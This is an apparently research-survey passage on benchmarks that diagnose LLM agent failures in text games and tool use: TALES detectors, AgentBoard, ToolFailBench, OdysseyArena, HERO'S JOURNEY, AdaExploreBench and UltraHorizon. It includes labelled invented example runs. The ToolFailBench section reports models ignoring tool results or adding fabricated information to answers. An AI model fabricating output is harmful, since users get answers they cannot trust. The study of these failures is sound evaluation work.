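The Rule Learning detector makes two passes over a trajectory. One pass looks for exact repeats of a command that has already produced an explicit error. In the notation used earlier, where oₖ₊₁ is the reply to the command aₖ, it flags step t if

aₜ = aₖ for some earlier step k, and oₖ₊₁ is an error message.

The other pass looks for loops, in which the agent repeats a sequence of commands word for word. It doesn't need an error message, so it can catch an agent that walks back and forth between two rooms. It should also catch the 36 prayers in *Zork I*, which the search for errors would miss because the game never rejected a prayer.

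The Situated Awareness detector compares each command with the true state. If the command refers to something that is unavailable, the detector assigns the reference to one of three groups:

- **Hallucination:** the thing never existed in the game.
- **Stale reference:** the thing existed earlier but no longer does, for example because the agent burned or ate it.
- **Scope violation:** the thing exists, but in a room that the agent has left.

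These groups improve on the criterion for hand-labelling grounded failures, which covered only things the game had never mentioned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt to take the red wire it had left in the workshop is a clear scope violation. However, an agent might also guess correctly that there is a lamp in a room it has never entered. This reference fits none of the three definitions, because the lamp exists and the agent has not left the lamp's room, even though the agent had no evidence for the lamp.

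### The detectors applied to an invented run

In this invented game, the agent has to put a mug on a shelf in the hallway. The opening text reads: "You are in a kitchen. On the table are a mug and a match. A door leads to the hallway." Cui and colleagues don't specify a minimum number of repeats for a loop, so here a sequence of two or more commands counts as a loop if the agent immediately repeats it.

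| Step | Action | What the game returns | Rule Learning detector | Situated Awareness detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | light match | The match flares up and burns away. | | |
| 2 | take lighter | You can't see that here. | | Hallucination |
| 3 | take match | You can't see that here. | | Stale reference |
| 4 | go to hallway | You are in the hallway. There is a shelf here. | | |
| 5 | take mug | You can't see that here. | | Scope violation |
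| 6 | take mug | You can't see that here. | Repeat after an error | Scope violation |
| 7 | go to kitchen | You are in the kitchen. On the table is a mug. | | |
| 8 | go to hallway | You are in the hallway. There is a shelf here. | | |
| 9 | go to kitchen | You are in the kitchen. On the table is a mug. | Loop | |
| 10 | go to hallway | You are in the hallway. There is a shelf here. | Loop | |
| 11 | get mug | You can't see that here. | | Scope violation |

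The Rule Learning detector flags three steps and the Situated Awareness detector flags five. Both flag step 6, so the eight flags cover seven steps. Step 11 repeats the mistake from step 6, but the Rule Learning detector misses the repeat because the agent wrote "get" instead of "take".

Step 6 is as ambiguous as the repeated "take apple" in the knife example. The two flags show that the command repeats a failed one and that the mug is in another room, but neither shows why the agent issued the command.

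Cui and colleagues don't explain how they count a step that both detectors flag, but their results suggest that some steps count more than once. Eleven of the 76 configurations average more than 100 failures per game, although a standard run stops after 100 steps. The highest average is 152.9, for Microsoft's Phi-3-medium.

The averages probably exceed 100 because both detectors flagged the same step, both Rule Learning passes flagged the same step, or a command named two unavailable things. If Phi-3-medium used all 100 steps in every run, it averaged about 1.5 flags per step. The averages could also exceed 100 if "per game" meant the sum of a model's five runs, but that seems unlikely because Claude Fable 5 played each game only once and its average of 4.4 is close to those of other top models with five runs.

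### What the detectors found

The 76 configurations account for about 45,900 of the released trajectories. A configuration is a model with particular settings, so OpenAI's o3 appears three times, with low, medium and high reasoning effort. The top ten average between 4.4 and 9.5 failures per game, compared with a median of 32 for all 76. Near the bottom of the leaderboard, almost every trajectory contains at least one failure.

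Models with higher scores have fewer failures, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between the two rankings. The calculation ranks the models by score, from highest to lowest, and by failures, from fewest to most:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, and n is the number of models. For the published averages, the squared differences add up to about 9,500, which gives 0.87. Two models contribute 30% of that sum. Google's Gemma 4 31B ranks 34th by score but 74th by failures, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks 54th by score but 18th by failures.

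| Model | TALES score | Failures per game, both kinds together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 52.5 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.4 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.1 | 132.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.5 | 11.6 |

Llama 4 Maverick has almost as few failures as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but less than a third of its score. An agent can get this result by trying many different commands that are valid but useless, or by repeating its mistakes in new words. The averages don't show whether Maverick did either.

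Part of the correlation arises because TALES counts failures per game, not per step, and a run ends when the agent completes the task. *tale suite trajectories downsampled*, an earlier, partial release of the data, lists the length of each run. In one ALFWorld game, Claude Sonnet 4 finished each of its five runs within 17 steps, 82 steps in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed one run in 50 steps and used all 100 steps in the other four, 450 in total. The weaker agent therefore had more than five times as many steps in which to fail.

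Jericho allows a fairer comparison because nearly all runs there use the full 100 steps. The top ten average 7.7 to 11.6 failures on Jericho, while GPT-6 Astra averages 7.1 in its first 100 steps and Claude Opus 5.5 averages 8.2. The newest models therefore commit about as many detectable failures as the best older ones. Cui and colleagues attribute GPT-6 Astra's much higher score in longer runs mainly to its ability to recover after a setback, which neither detector measures.

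The main tables add Rule Learning and Situated Awareness failures together, so they can't show whether a model is worse at learning rules or at tracking its situation. But Cui and colleagues calculated separate rates when they studied which models gain from extra steps, and the two rates predicted those gains very differently. The earlier data release has no field for either kind of failure, so separating them requires running the detectors again.

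The automatic counts can be compared with the hand labels for the four Claude models that have both. The hand-labelled figures below are the sum of the inductive and grounded failures in each log.

| Model | Labelled by hand, per log (seven difficult games) | Detected automatically, per game (all 122 games) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3.1 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not thinking | 6.4 | 15.7 |
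| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28.1 | 22.3 |

Hand labelling and the detectors rank the models in the same order, but hand labelling finds nine times as many failures for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, while the detectors find only twice as many. This is weak evidence about the detectors' accuracy, because the games differ and one long loop can dominate the failure count in seven logs. Running the detectors on the 28 labelled logs and comparing the results with the labels step by step would be a better test.

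### What the detectors miss

The most serious gap is that neither detector catches an agent that breaks the same rule again with a different command. In the knife and apple example, the agent's first "take apple" broke the same rule as its earlier "take plate". The Rule Learning detector doesn't flag it because the two commands are different, and the Situated Awareness detector doesn't flag it because the apple is there. An agent could break the one-object rule with ten different objects in turn and never be flagged, even though this would be very clear evidence that it had not learned the rule.

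Many automatic checks and some human ones share this limitation. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with software tools, defines a "repeated call" as a call to the same tool with exactly the same arguments. That definition is easy to apply consistently, but an agent can avoid the label by changing one irrelevant value.

A detector could handle simple rewording fairly easily. A text game's parser already has to treat "get mug" and "take mug" as the same action, so the detector could compare parsed actions instead of typed words. Recognizing that "take apple" and "take plate" break the same rule is harder, because someone has to write the rule down. That is feasible for ALFWorld's one-object limit, but it would take a lot of work for all 122 games, especially the human-written ones, where many rules apply to a single puzzle.

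The Situated Awareness detector similarly misses cases where an object is present but not in the condition the agent assumes. Suppose the agent has to serve a hot potato, forgets that it never switched the oven on, and puts the cold potato on a plate. The detector flags nothing because the potato and the plate are both available. But this is a grounded failure, because the agent has a false belief about the current state.

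A misread message can also escape both detectors, at least for a while. An agent might take "Nothing happens" to mean that it has picked up the apple, then walk to a fridge in another room. Neither detector flags the walk, because it doesn't repeat an action or refer to anything unavailable. When the agent then types "put apple in fridge", the Situated Awareness detector can flag a scope violation, because the apple is still in the room the agent left. The flag is correct, but it marks a consequence of the mistake and doesn't identify the misread message as the cause.

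A Rule Learning flag can also come from a mistake about the state. If the agent knows the one-object rule but has forgotten that it is holding a knife, it may type "take apple" several times. The Rule Learning detector flags each repeat, and the Situated Awareness detector flags none. The replay shows that the agent is holding the knife, but not whether the agent knows this.

| What went wrong | Example | Rule Learning detector | Situated Awareness detector |
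| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent broke a known rule with a new command | "take apple" after "take plate" failed for the same reason | No flag | No flag |
| The agent misjudged the condition of a present object | Serving a potato from an oven that was never on | No flag | No flag |
| The agent misread a failure as a success | Walking away without the apple | No flag | Flag only when it tries to use the apple |
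| The agent forgot what it was holding | "take apple", typed repeatedly | Flag | No flag |

The detectors can also produce false positives. A search that compares only the words of commands may flag sensible repeats, such as attacking the troll in *Zork I* again or retrying a locked door after finding the key.

Differences in wording may also bias comparisons between models. If TALES can't switch off the randomness in a model's output, that model may vary its wording more and so receive fewer Rule Learning flags for equally poor play. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

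Despite these gaps, a flag from either detector is fairly good evidence that something went wrong at that step, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that the step was sound. The counts are therefore more useful for finding steps worth examining than for estimating how often an agent fails to learn.

### Why there is no detector for strategy

Cui and colleagues did not build a detector for Strategic Action because poor choices are hard to distinguish from affordance discovery, in which the model finds out what an object can be used for. Judging a choice requires an assumption about what the model already knows.

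Suppose an agent in a text adventure rubs a lamp, and nothing happens. The agent wasted a step if it already knew that the lamp was ordinary, but otherwise the action may have been a sensible test. The trajectory is the same in both cases. A program that compared each action with a walkthrough would penalize every action that gathers information, because a walkthrough already includes the solution.

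The hallucination category raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An agent that types "take lighter" in a kitchen may believe it has read about a lighter, or it may be guessing that the kitchen contains one. The detector treats both cases alike, although players sometimes guess because descriptions in text adventures don't always mention everything in a room.

The omission matters because Cui and colleagues consider Strategic Action the main obstacle on Jericho. They compared five strong configurations that reason before acting with five that don't. The agents that reason first ran out of steps before completing the game in 96.4% of runs, compared with 99.2% for the others, although seven of the 54 games can be completed in 50 steps.

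In one run of *Zork I*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 points by step 71. It spent most of its remaining steps walking through places it had already visited and retrying actions that had failed. Some of those steps may trigger a Rule Learning flag, but returning to an old room by a new route would not.

Cui and colleagues used indirect measures of exploration instead. One is how often, in the last quarter of a run, the agent reads an observation it has not seen before. This rate was 52.8% with thinking and 37.9% without. A high rate suggests productive exploration, but an agent can see many new rooms without getting closer to its goal.

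### AgentBoard's "grounding accuracy"

An older and simpler approach is to count how many of an agent's commands are valid. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in nine environments, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and shortened versions of Jericho's games. It defined grounding as turning a high-level plan into actions that the environment can execute, and grounding accuracy as the percentage of actions that are valid.

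This measure combines several kinds of mistake. "Grab mug" may be invalid because the parser doesn't accept the word "grab", and "take mug" may be invalid because the mug is in another room. An agent that has not learned the parser's vocabulary can therefore get the same score as one that has lost track of its location. In the invented run above, six of the eleven commands are valid, including the five spent walking between the kitchen and the hallway, so the grounding accuracy is 55%.

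Valid commands don't necessarily lead to success, as GPT-4's results show:

| Environment | Valid actions (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 82.6 | 43.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 22.8 | 52.2 |
| Jericho | 100.0 | 35.0 |

Of these three environments, GPT-4 completed the most tasks in ScienceWorld, where most of its commands were invalid. A failed command there usually wastes one step, so an agent can recover from many. In Jericho, the form of GPT-4's commands was evidently not the problem. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which it unlocked a cell door but never explored the gadgets in the room that could have distracted the guards.

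The Jericho scores may be so high because of how AgentBoard checks validity. Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, reached 99.5% there without completing any tasks. In TALES, much stronger models run without thinking got parser errors on 9.7% of their Jericho commands. AgentBoard's agents had an example to follow and could ask for a list of valid actions, which would have helped. But a small model that makes almost no progress is unlikely to word its commands better than Claude Sonnet 4, so AgentBoard probably counted some commands as valid that the game had rejected.

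The TALES detectors are more informative than grounding accuracy because they separate repeated errors from references to unavailable things. They also ignore a first parser error, because trying a command is often a reasonable way to find out whether a game accepts it.

### Separating failures in tool use

Failures are easier to tell apart when a test uses different tasks to elicit each one. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) does this for models that answer questions using software tools. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool to find the right value, such as a share price. The other 250 are controls that the model should answer without a tool.

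In each task, the model first receives the question and decides whether to call a tool. If it does, the benchmark supplies a prepared result, and the model must then answer without further calls. The prepared result is deliberately different from the value the model has probably memorized, so the answer shows whether the model used the result.

Soni gives every response to a tool-required task exactly one label:

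- **Correct:** the model called the expected tool and used the result.
- **Tool-Skip:** it made no valid call.
- **Result-Ignore:** it made the call but didn't use the result.
- **Output-Fabrication:** it made the call but added invented information to the answer.

Result-Ignore is close to grounded failures that involve the latest feedback, because the relevant message has just arrived and the model needs no hidden rule to use it. Output-Fabrication resembles the hallucinations that the TALES detector finds. Skipping a necessary call is more like a strategic mistake, since the model never collects the evidence.

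Separate labels reveal differences that a single score hides:

| Model | Correct (%) | Skipped the call (%) | Ignored the result (%) | Fabricated output (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini give correct responses almost equally often, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignores results about eight times as often. The pooled count in TALES could hide an equally large difference between Rule Learning and Situated Awareness failures.

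Soni's labels come from a majority vote between a simple program and two language models. The program checks whether the expected value appears in the answer, so it can wrongly report a failure when a model states the value in another form. The two language models together overruled it in 8.4% of judgments. On average, the program alone rated 71.1% of responses correct, and the vote raised this to 75.0%. Exact matching therefore made these models look worse than they were. It can have the opposite effect in TALES, where it misses an agent's reworded repeats.

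The two language-model judges agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77, much higher than the 0.30 to 0.53 that Huang and colleagues found for failures in text games. One likely reason is that each task has a known correct value, so the judges rarely have to infer the agent's reasoning.

Even here, the label doesn't show the cause. A model might ignore a share price because it overlooked the result or because it relied more on its memory. After Soni excluded two Llama models that called tools unnecessarily, the median model ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, by the program's count. Soni suggests that memorized financial figures may compete with the tool's result, but doesn't claim to observe where a wrong value comes from.

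Giving each response one label also avoids the double counting that seems to affect TALES. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) takes a related approach to overlapping errors, looking for the earliest stage at which a model departs from the intended process. The stages include choosing a tool, filling in the values and handling the result. If a model chooses the wrong tool and then misuses the result, the diagnosis starts with the choice of tool.

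In the knife example, however, both possible mistakes occur at the same stage, when the agent chooses its next command, so looking for the earliest stage would not separate them. ToolFailBench avoids that problem by allowing only one round of tool calls per task. The model therefore has no long history in which to learn a rule or lose track of the state, and it cannot repeat a failed call or learn from the failure.

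## Benchmarks built to test rule learning

In a text game, an agent must learn the rules and track the state at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two it failed at. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by building small artificial environments that hide the rules but make the state easy to read at every step. If an agent fails in one of these, the most likely reason is that it did not work out the rules.

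An agent that fails a rule-learning benchmark isn't necessarily bad at induction. It may never have seen enough evidence to learn the rule, it may have forgotten what it saw, or it may have known the rule and applied it badly.

### A hidden rule with every light visible

The Turn On Lights puzzle in *OdysseyArena* follows this design closely. The agent has to turn on several lights that all start off. It toggles one light per step, then sees which lights are on. Each light responds only if other lights meet a hidden condition. Otherwise the agent gets a failure message that doesn't explain why. The conditions stay fixed during a run but differ between puzzles, so a model can't recall them from training.

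In this invented run, light 1 always responds, light 2 responds only if light 1 is on, and light 3 responds only if light 2 is on and light 1 is off.

| Step | Agent toggles | Result | Lights on afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Light 3 | Fails | None |
| 2 | Light 1 | Works | 1 |
| 3 | Light 2 | Works | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Light 1 | Works | 2 |
| 5 | Light 3 | Works | 2, 3 |
| 6 | Light 1 | Works | 1, 2, 3 |

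The real puzzles are harder, and the agent has 200 steps. The table below gives the percentage of 30 puzzles that models solved, first with the conditions hidden and then with them in the prompt. People solved 81.7% with the conditions hidden.

| Model | Rules hidden | Rules given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.3 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 14.2 | 100.0 |
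| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 10.0 |

The perfect scores show that the stronger models could read the lights and plan a solution. Llama 3.1 8B failed nearly as often with the rules as without them, so its failures are weak evidence about its ability to learn rules.

Even for the stronger models, the comparison doesn't fully isolate induction. A model that knows the conditions can plan the whole solution at the start, while one that doesn't has to remember dozens of experiments. In another *OdysseyArena* environment, the agent installs software packages with hidden compatibility rules. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 65.8% of runs when it could read the last 200 turns, 76.7% with 100 turns and 70.8% with 50. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a long record can hinder the agent and that a short one can leave out useful evidence.

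Agents can fail even when they are given the rules. In Energy Dispatch, the agent runs a power grid whose wind and solar output follows hidden cycles of 15 to 25 days. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 30.0% of runs without the rules and 16.7% with them. With 30 tasks, that drop could be chance, but the low score with the rules shows that something other than induction limited the model. The agent has to apply the cycle to the right day while meeting targets for demand, cost, carbon and stability.

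### When two rules fit all the evidence

After step 5 of the invented run, the agent has tried light 3 twice. It failed when every light was off and worked when only light 2 was on. Two rules fit both results:

- Light 3 responds if light 2 is on.
- Light 3 responds if light 2 is on and light 1 is off.

The rules make different predictions only when lights 1 and 2 are both on, and the agent has not tried that. If it believes the first rule and later toggles light 3 in that situation, it will fail, but not because it reasoned badly from its evidence.

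A rule is identifiable if the evidence leaves no alternative. Let D be the evidence so far, as pairs of a situation x and an outcome y, and let H be the set of rules the agent might consider. The rules that still fit are:

V(D) = {h ∈ H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in D}

The evidence identifies the rule if V(D) contains exactly one member. To judge a single action, it is enough that every rule in V(D) predicts the same outcome for that action. This specifies what the definition of an inductive failure means by "sufficient evidence". If the rules in V(D) disagree, a wrong guess is not an inductive failure, although an agent that treats its guess as certain is overconfident.

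*OdysseyArena* uses almost the same example to explain why Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved some puzzles on one attempt but not on another. It attributes the wrong conclusion to poor exploration, which seems right because one more test would have settled the question.

An agent that learns from fixed examples can't run that test, so the experimenter has to choose examples that identify the rule. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a set of text games in which a warrior must defeat a guardian with the right weapon. Suppose the agent reads about two earlier victories:

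| | Prophet | Chirurgeon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranger | Large red weapon | Unknown |
| Captain | Unknown | Short purple weapon |

A guardian's class (ranger or captain) might determine the weapon's size and the guardian's role (prophet or chirurgeon) its colour, or the class might determine the colour and the role the size. Defeating a ranger who is a chirurgeon would require a large purple weapon under the first rule and a short red one under the second. A third victory, won against that guardian with a large purple weapon, would rule out the second rule and leave only one answer for the last combination of class and role.

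Zheng and colleagues express the requirement as a graph. Each class and each role is a point, and each example is a line between the class and role it contains. For this kind of rule, the examples must connect all the points. With only the first two victories, the graph has two separate pieces.

Even then, the examples identify the rule only among rules of a certain form. A list that assigns an arbitrary weapon to every combination could also fit the three victories and give any answer for the fourth. Whether the examples identify the rule therefore depends on H, and an agent that considers a wider set of rules than the experimenter had in mind may still have to choose between several that fit.

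### Learning from examples someone else chose

*HERO'S JOURNEY* has eight kinds of task. In four, the hidden rule determines which weapon to buy. In the other four, it determines an extra step, such as a ritual before or after buying the weapon. The agent reads the examples, mixed with four irrelevant stories, and then plays against a guardian with a new combination of traits. If it brings the wrong weapon, it has to go back and try again.

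Because an agent could succeed by trying every weapon, Zheng and colleagues multiply its success rate by its efficiency:

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts an exhaustive search would need, and t is the number the agent used. With nine possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25, and on the ninth 0. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule and had another model grade the answer.

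The table gives both scores, each out of 1, for four of the tasks. "Played" is the score for acting, and "stated" is the score for describing the rule.

| Hidden rule | Humans: played / stated | GPT-OSS-120B: played / stated | GPT-5.4-mini: played / stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class sets size, role sets colour | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.60 |
| Class decides whether role sets size or colour | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.00 |
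| Class sets the extra step, role sets its position | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| Class sets the extra step and its position, but one role overrides it | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.21 / 0.30 |

The models do better than people on the first task and much worse on the third. But only seven people took part, and each model could write at most 512 tokens per response, which left little room for reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also tested four other models (Qwen3.5-27B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Flash), but none of the six is among the strongest of 2026.

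The researchers varied the number of examples to check whether the models were using them to infer the rule. On most tasks, scores rose until there were enough examples to identify the rule, then stayed level even when the researchers doubled the number. This is what one would expect if the models were inferring the rule.

The second task in the table was an exception. Scores peaked when the examples were still incomplete and then fell. With few examples, the agent has seen only a few weapons, and if the right one is among them, it can succeed fairly often by copying. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.35 on this task without ever stating any part of the rule correctly. A correct action is weak evidence of induction when the set of plausible answers is small.

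In the third task, GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite problem, often stating part of the rule but almost never acting efficiently on it. To examine this gap directly, Zheng and colleagues compared playing the game with naming the right weapon or sequence of steps. On the step tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.27 higher when it just had to name the steps, even though only the game gives partial credit for later attempts.

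Some of this gap probably comes from grounding failures. The agent has to keep track of where it is, which item it has bought and which steps it has completed. People had trouble with this too, and lost points by mistyping names or going to the wrong place even when they knew the rule.

### Letting the agent choose its own experiments

In active induction, the agent also has to find the evidence. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 256 simulated decision problems. In one, the agent supervises a factory and chooses one of four actions for each work order, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another production line. Each order has eight numbers, such as the remaining hours of labour, but only three affect the best choice.

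The agent learns in advance that the hidden rule belongs to one of four families:

- **Additive:** the relevant numbers contribute to a weighted sum.
- **Conjunctive:** the weakest of several conditions decides the outcome.
- **Disjunctive:** the strongest condition decides the outcome.
- **Lexicographic:** the agent should check the numbers in a fixed order of priority and use the first decisive one.

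Before each batch of eight orders, the agent may invent up to 16 test orders and see how much reward each action would earn. About halfway through, the rule changes without notice. One number stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses.

The scores below run from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones. Wang and colleagues normally delete completed orders from the agent's history, so it has to rely on its own tests. In the "past orders visible" condition, they leave these orders in.

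| Model | Standard test | No rule change | Past orders visible | Testing compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best standard score, 67.3, but did not take part in the other conditions.

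Leaving past orders in the history raised scores by an average of 10.3 points across seven models. Requiring models to run tests didn't help. GPT-6 Luna ran 68 distinct tests when required to, instead of 23, and scored slightly lower. Most of these models could evidently learn from more evidence than they collected, and more tests didn't help when they were uninformative. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though they did not directly measure how informative the tests were.

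An agent that reasons perfectly but runs uninformative tests will fail an active benchmark with the same final score as an agent that can't infer rules. Under the definition of an inductive failure, only the second agent has failed at induction, because the first, like the bandit agents that stopped trying new buttons, didn't gather enough evidence. Experimenters could separate the two by listing the rules that fit each agent's own test results and counting a wrong choice as an inductive failure only when all those rules agreed on a better one. That is feasible here because a program generates the rules.

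Passive tests avoid this problem but leave out part of what an agent must do in an unfamiliar environment. They also have their own confounds, because adding examples adds text to read. When past orders were visible, Qwen3.8-27B did worse and ran fewer than half as many tests, so it may have relied on orders from before the rule changed.

The rule change also requires grounding. If rules can change, the rule now in force is a fact about the current state, and an agent that keeps using an old rule is acting on outdated information. In one run by GPT-6 Sol, even a clean design did little to separate the two kinds of failure. After the change, the model ran two tests that differed only in how fast a production line's output was rising. The results showed that a faster rise now called for stronger action, the reverse of the earlier rule. The model still chose the strongest action for an order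 whose line was slowing sharply, and at the end it reported the rule in its old direction.

The agent had the two tests in its history, and they were enough to establish the new direction, so this is an inductive failure. But the results had arrived immediately before the choice, so the action also failed to fit the latest feedback. The design rules out a lack of evidence as the cause, but it doesn't settle whether to label this a failure of inductive or grounded reasoning.

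### Rules that depend on what the agent has done

The state is harder to follow in Luo and colleagues' UltraHorizon. In its Mystery Grid, the agent walks around a ten-by-ten board and must work out what each of five letters does. Stepping on B at the edge of the board earns three points. Stepping on A earns two points if the total number of steps is divisible by three and loses one otherwise. Every odd-numbered visit to a C earns one point, and even-numbered visits earn nothing.

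A tool reports the agent's position, energy, score and step count, but not how many times it has visited each letter, so the agent has to keep count itself to learn the rule for C. Suppose it steps on four Cs and receives 1, 0, 1 and 0 points. If it forgets the second visit, its record becomes 1, 1, 0, which doesn't fit the correct rule. Because of this mistake about the state, the agent can't recover the rule from its record, however well it reasons.

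Luo and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and used another model to grade the rules they submitted. Across this and two other environments, people averaged 26.5 points out of 100 and the best model averaged 14.3. To find out whether the rules or the length of the task caused the difficulty, they varied the number of letters on the grid for one model, GLM-4.5, with no limit on how long it could explore. GLM-4.5 earned 34.4% of the available points with one letter and 5.6% with five.

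They conclude that the main obstacle is the length of the tasks, not the difficulty of individual rules. Another possible explanation is that the model collected too little evidence about each letter when there were five. It made about 46 tool calls with one letter and 88 with five, which is fewer than 18 per rule. Its score of 34.4% with a single letter also suggests that even one rule was hard.

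Luo and colleagues describe eight patterns of error in the transcripts and attribute them to in-context locking (the clinging to early assumptions described earlier), a lack of basic abilities such as planning and memory, or both. In a simulated genetics laboratory, for instance, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly crossed blue and white organisms and wrote nearly identical notes each time, which the researchers attribute to locking alone. They attribute memory errors and poorly controlled experiments to missing abilities, and three of the eight patterns, including settling on a hypothesis too early, to both causes.

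The statistical evidence for locking is that GLM-4.5's word choices became more predictable as a run went on. An agent learning the rules would also become more predictable, but GLM-4.5's scores were too low for learning to explain much of the change. Nor can predictability distinguish between a model that keeps applying a false rule and one that copies its own earlier replies.

### Whether written reasoning helps or hurts

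In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (May 2025) reported that models which reason before answering were worse at finding hidden rules than models which don't. They gave models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that mixed familiar rules with invented ones, and asked them to state the rules. Under one invented rule, a chess piece could move any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

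Most models identified over 90% of the familiar rules. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which don't reason before answering, scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. This gap between non-reasoning and reasoning models appeared in all four games.

Jin and colleagues explain this by treating reasoning as a series of sub-questions, each of which moves the model's belief towards or away from the truth. If eₖ is the error after step k, then:

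eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε

Here α is how relevant the sub-question is, γ is how far the model moves its belief in response to the answer, and ε is random error in that answer. If α is negative, the sub-question is misleading and each step increases the error. They argue that reasoning beyond some best number of steps does harm. But if α, γ and the amount of noise stay constant, the expected squared error changes in only one direction as steps are added. A best stopping point therefore requires another assumption, such as later questions being worse than earlier ones.

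Model size may also explain part of the gap, since two of the four reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. Size probably doesn't explain the poor results of OpenAI's o3. Ambiguous examples may have affected the results too, since each chess piece might appear only three times, and a few moves can fit several rules. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, judged whether each answer matched the intended rule.

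None of the three 2026 benchmarks repeats these games, so whether the finding holds for current models is still open. The nearest evidence points the other way. *OdysseyArena* ran GPT-OSS-120B, which dates from 2025, on the lights puzzle with three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Rules hidden | Rules given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 7.5 | 36.7 |
| Medium | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| High | 27.5 | 100.0 |

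When the rules were hidden, the model did better with each increase in reasoning. The gain from low to medium may come largely from applying rules better, because the model improved even more over the same step when it was given the rules. At medium, it already solved every puzzle when given the rules, so the gain from medium to high must come from finding them, whether through better experiments or better inferences.

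Both results could be right, because Jin and colleagues gave the models fixed records, while an agent in the lights puzzle can use its reasoning to choose the next test and discover that a guess was wrong. The kind of reasoning also seems to matter. When Zheng and colleagues had two models reason before each action in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, scores did not reliably improve. Methods that made the models propose a rule and revise it against the evidence raised the average score by 0.06 to 0.10, but the gains were reliable only on the weapon tasks.

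## Supplying the missing rule or state to see which one was lacking

If an agent fails because it doesn't know a rule, it should do better once someone tells it the rule. *OdysseyArena* tested this by supplying only rules. A fuller experiment would also give some agents the current state and compare the two effects.

### A two-by-two experiment

Consider again the agent that is holding a knife and has just failed to take an apple. An experimenter could save the run at this point and continue it in four copies:

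- The first copy gets no extra information.
- The second gets the rule: "You can hold only one object at a time."
- The third gets the state: "You are holding a knife."
- The fourth gets both sentences.

Suppose the experimenter does this with 100 saved runs that look alike. The table uses invented numbers to show how many agents would go on to finish the task, depending on what the unsuccessful ones lacked.

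| What the agents lack | No help | Rule | State | Rule and state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule | 40 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| The state | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| The rule in some runs, the state in others | 40 | 65 | 65 | 90 |
| Both, in the same runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Both, but either one lets them work out the other | 40 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Something else | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When agents lack both in the same runs, neither sentence helps alone. An experimenter who tried the sentences only separately would wrongly conclude that the agents needed neither. The usual measure of such a pattern is the interaction, where S is the score in each condition:

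I = S(both) − S(rule) − S(state) + S(none)

Here it is 90 − 40 − 40 + 40 = 50. It is −50 when either sentence alone is enough, which can happen because an agent told the rule may infer from its failed command that its hand is full. It is zero in the other four rows.

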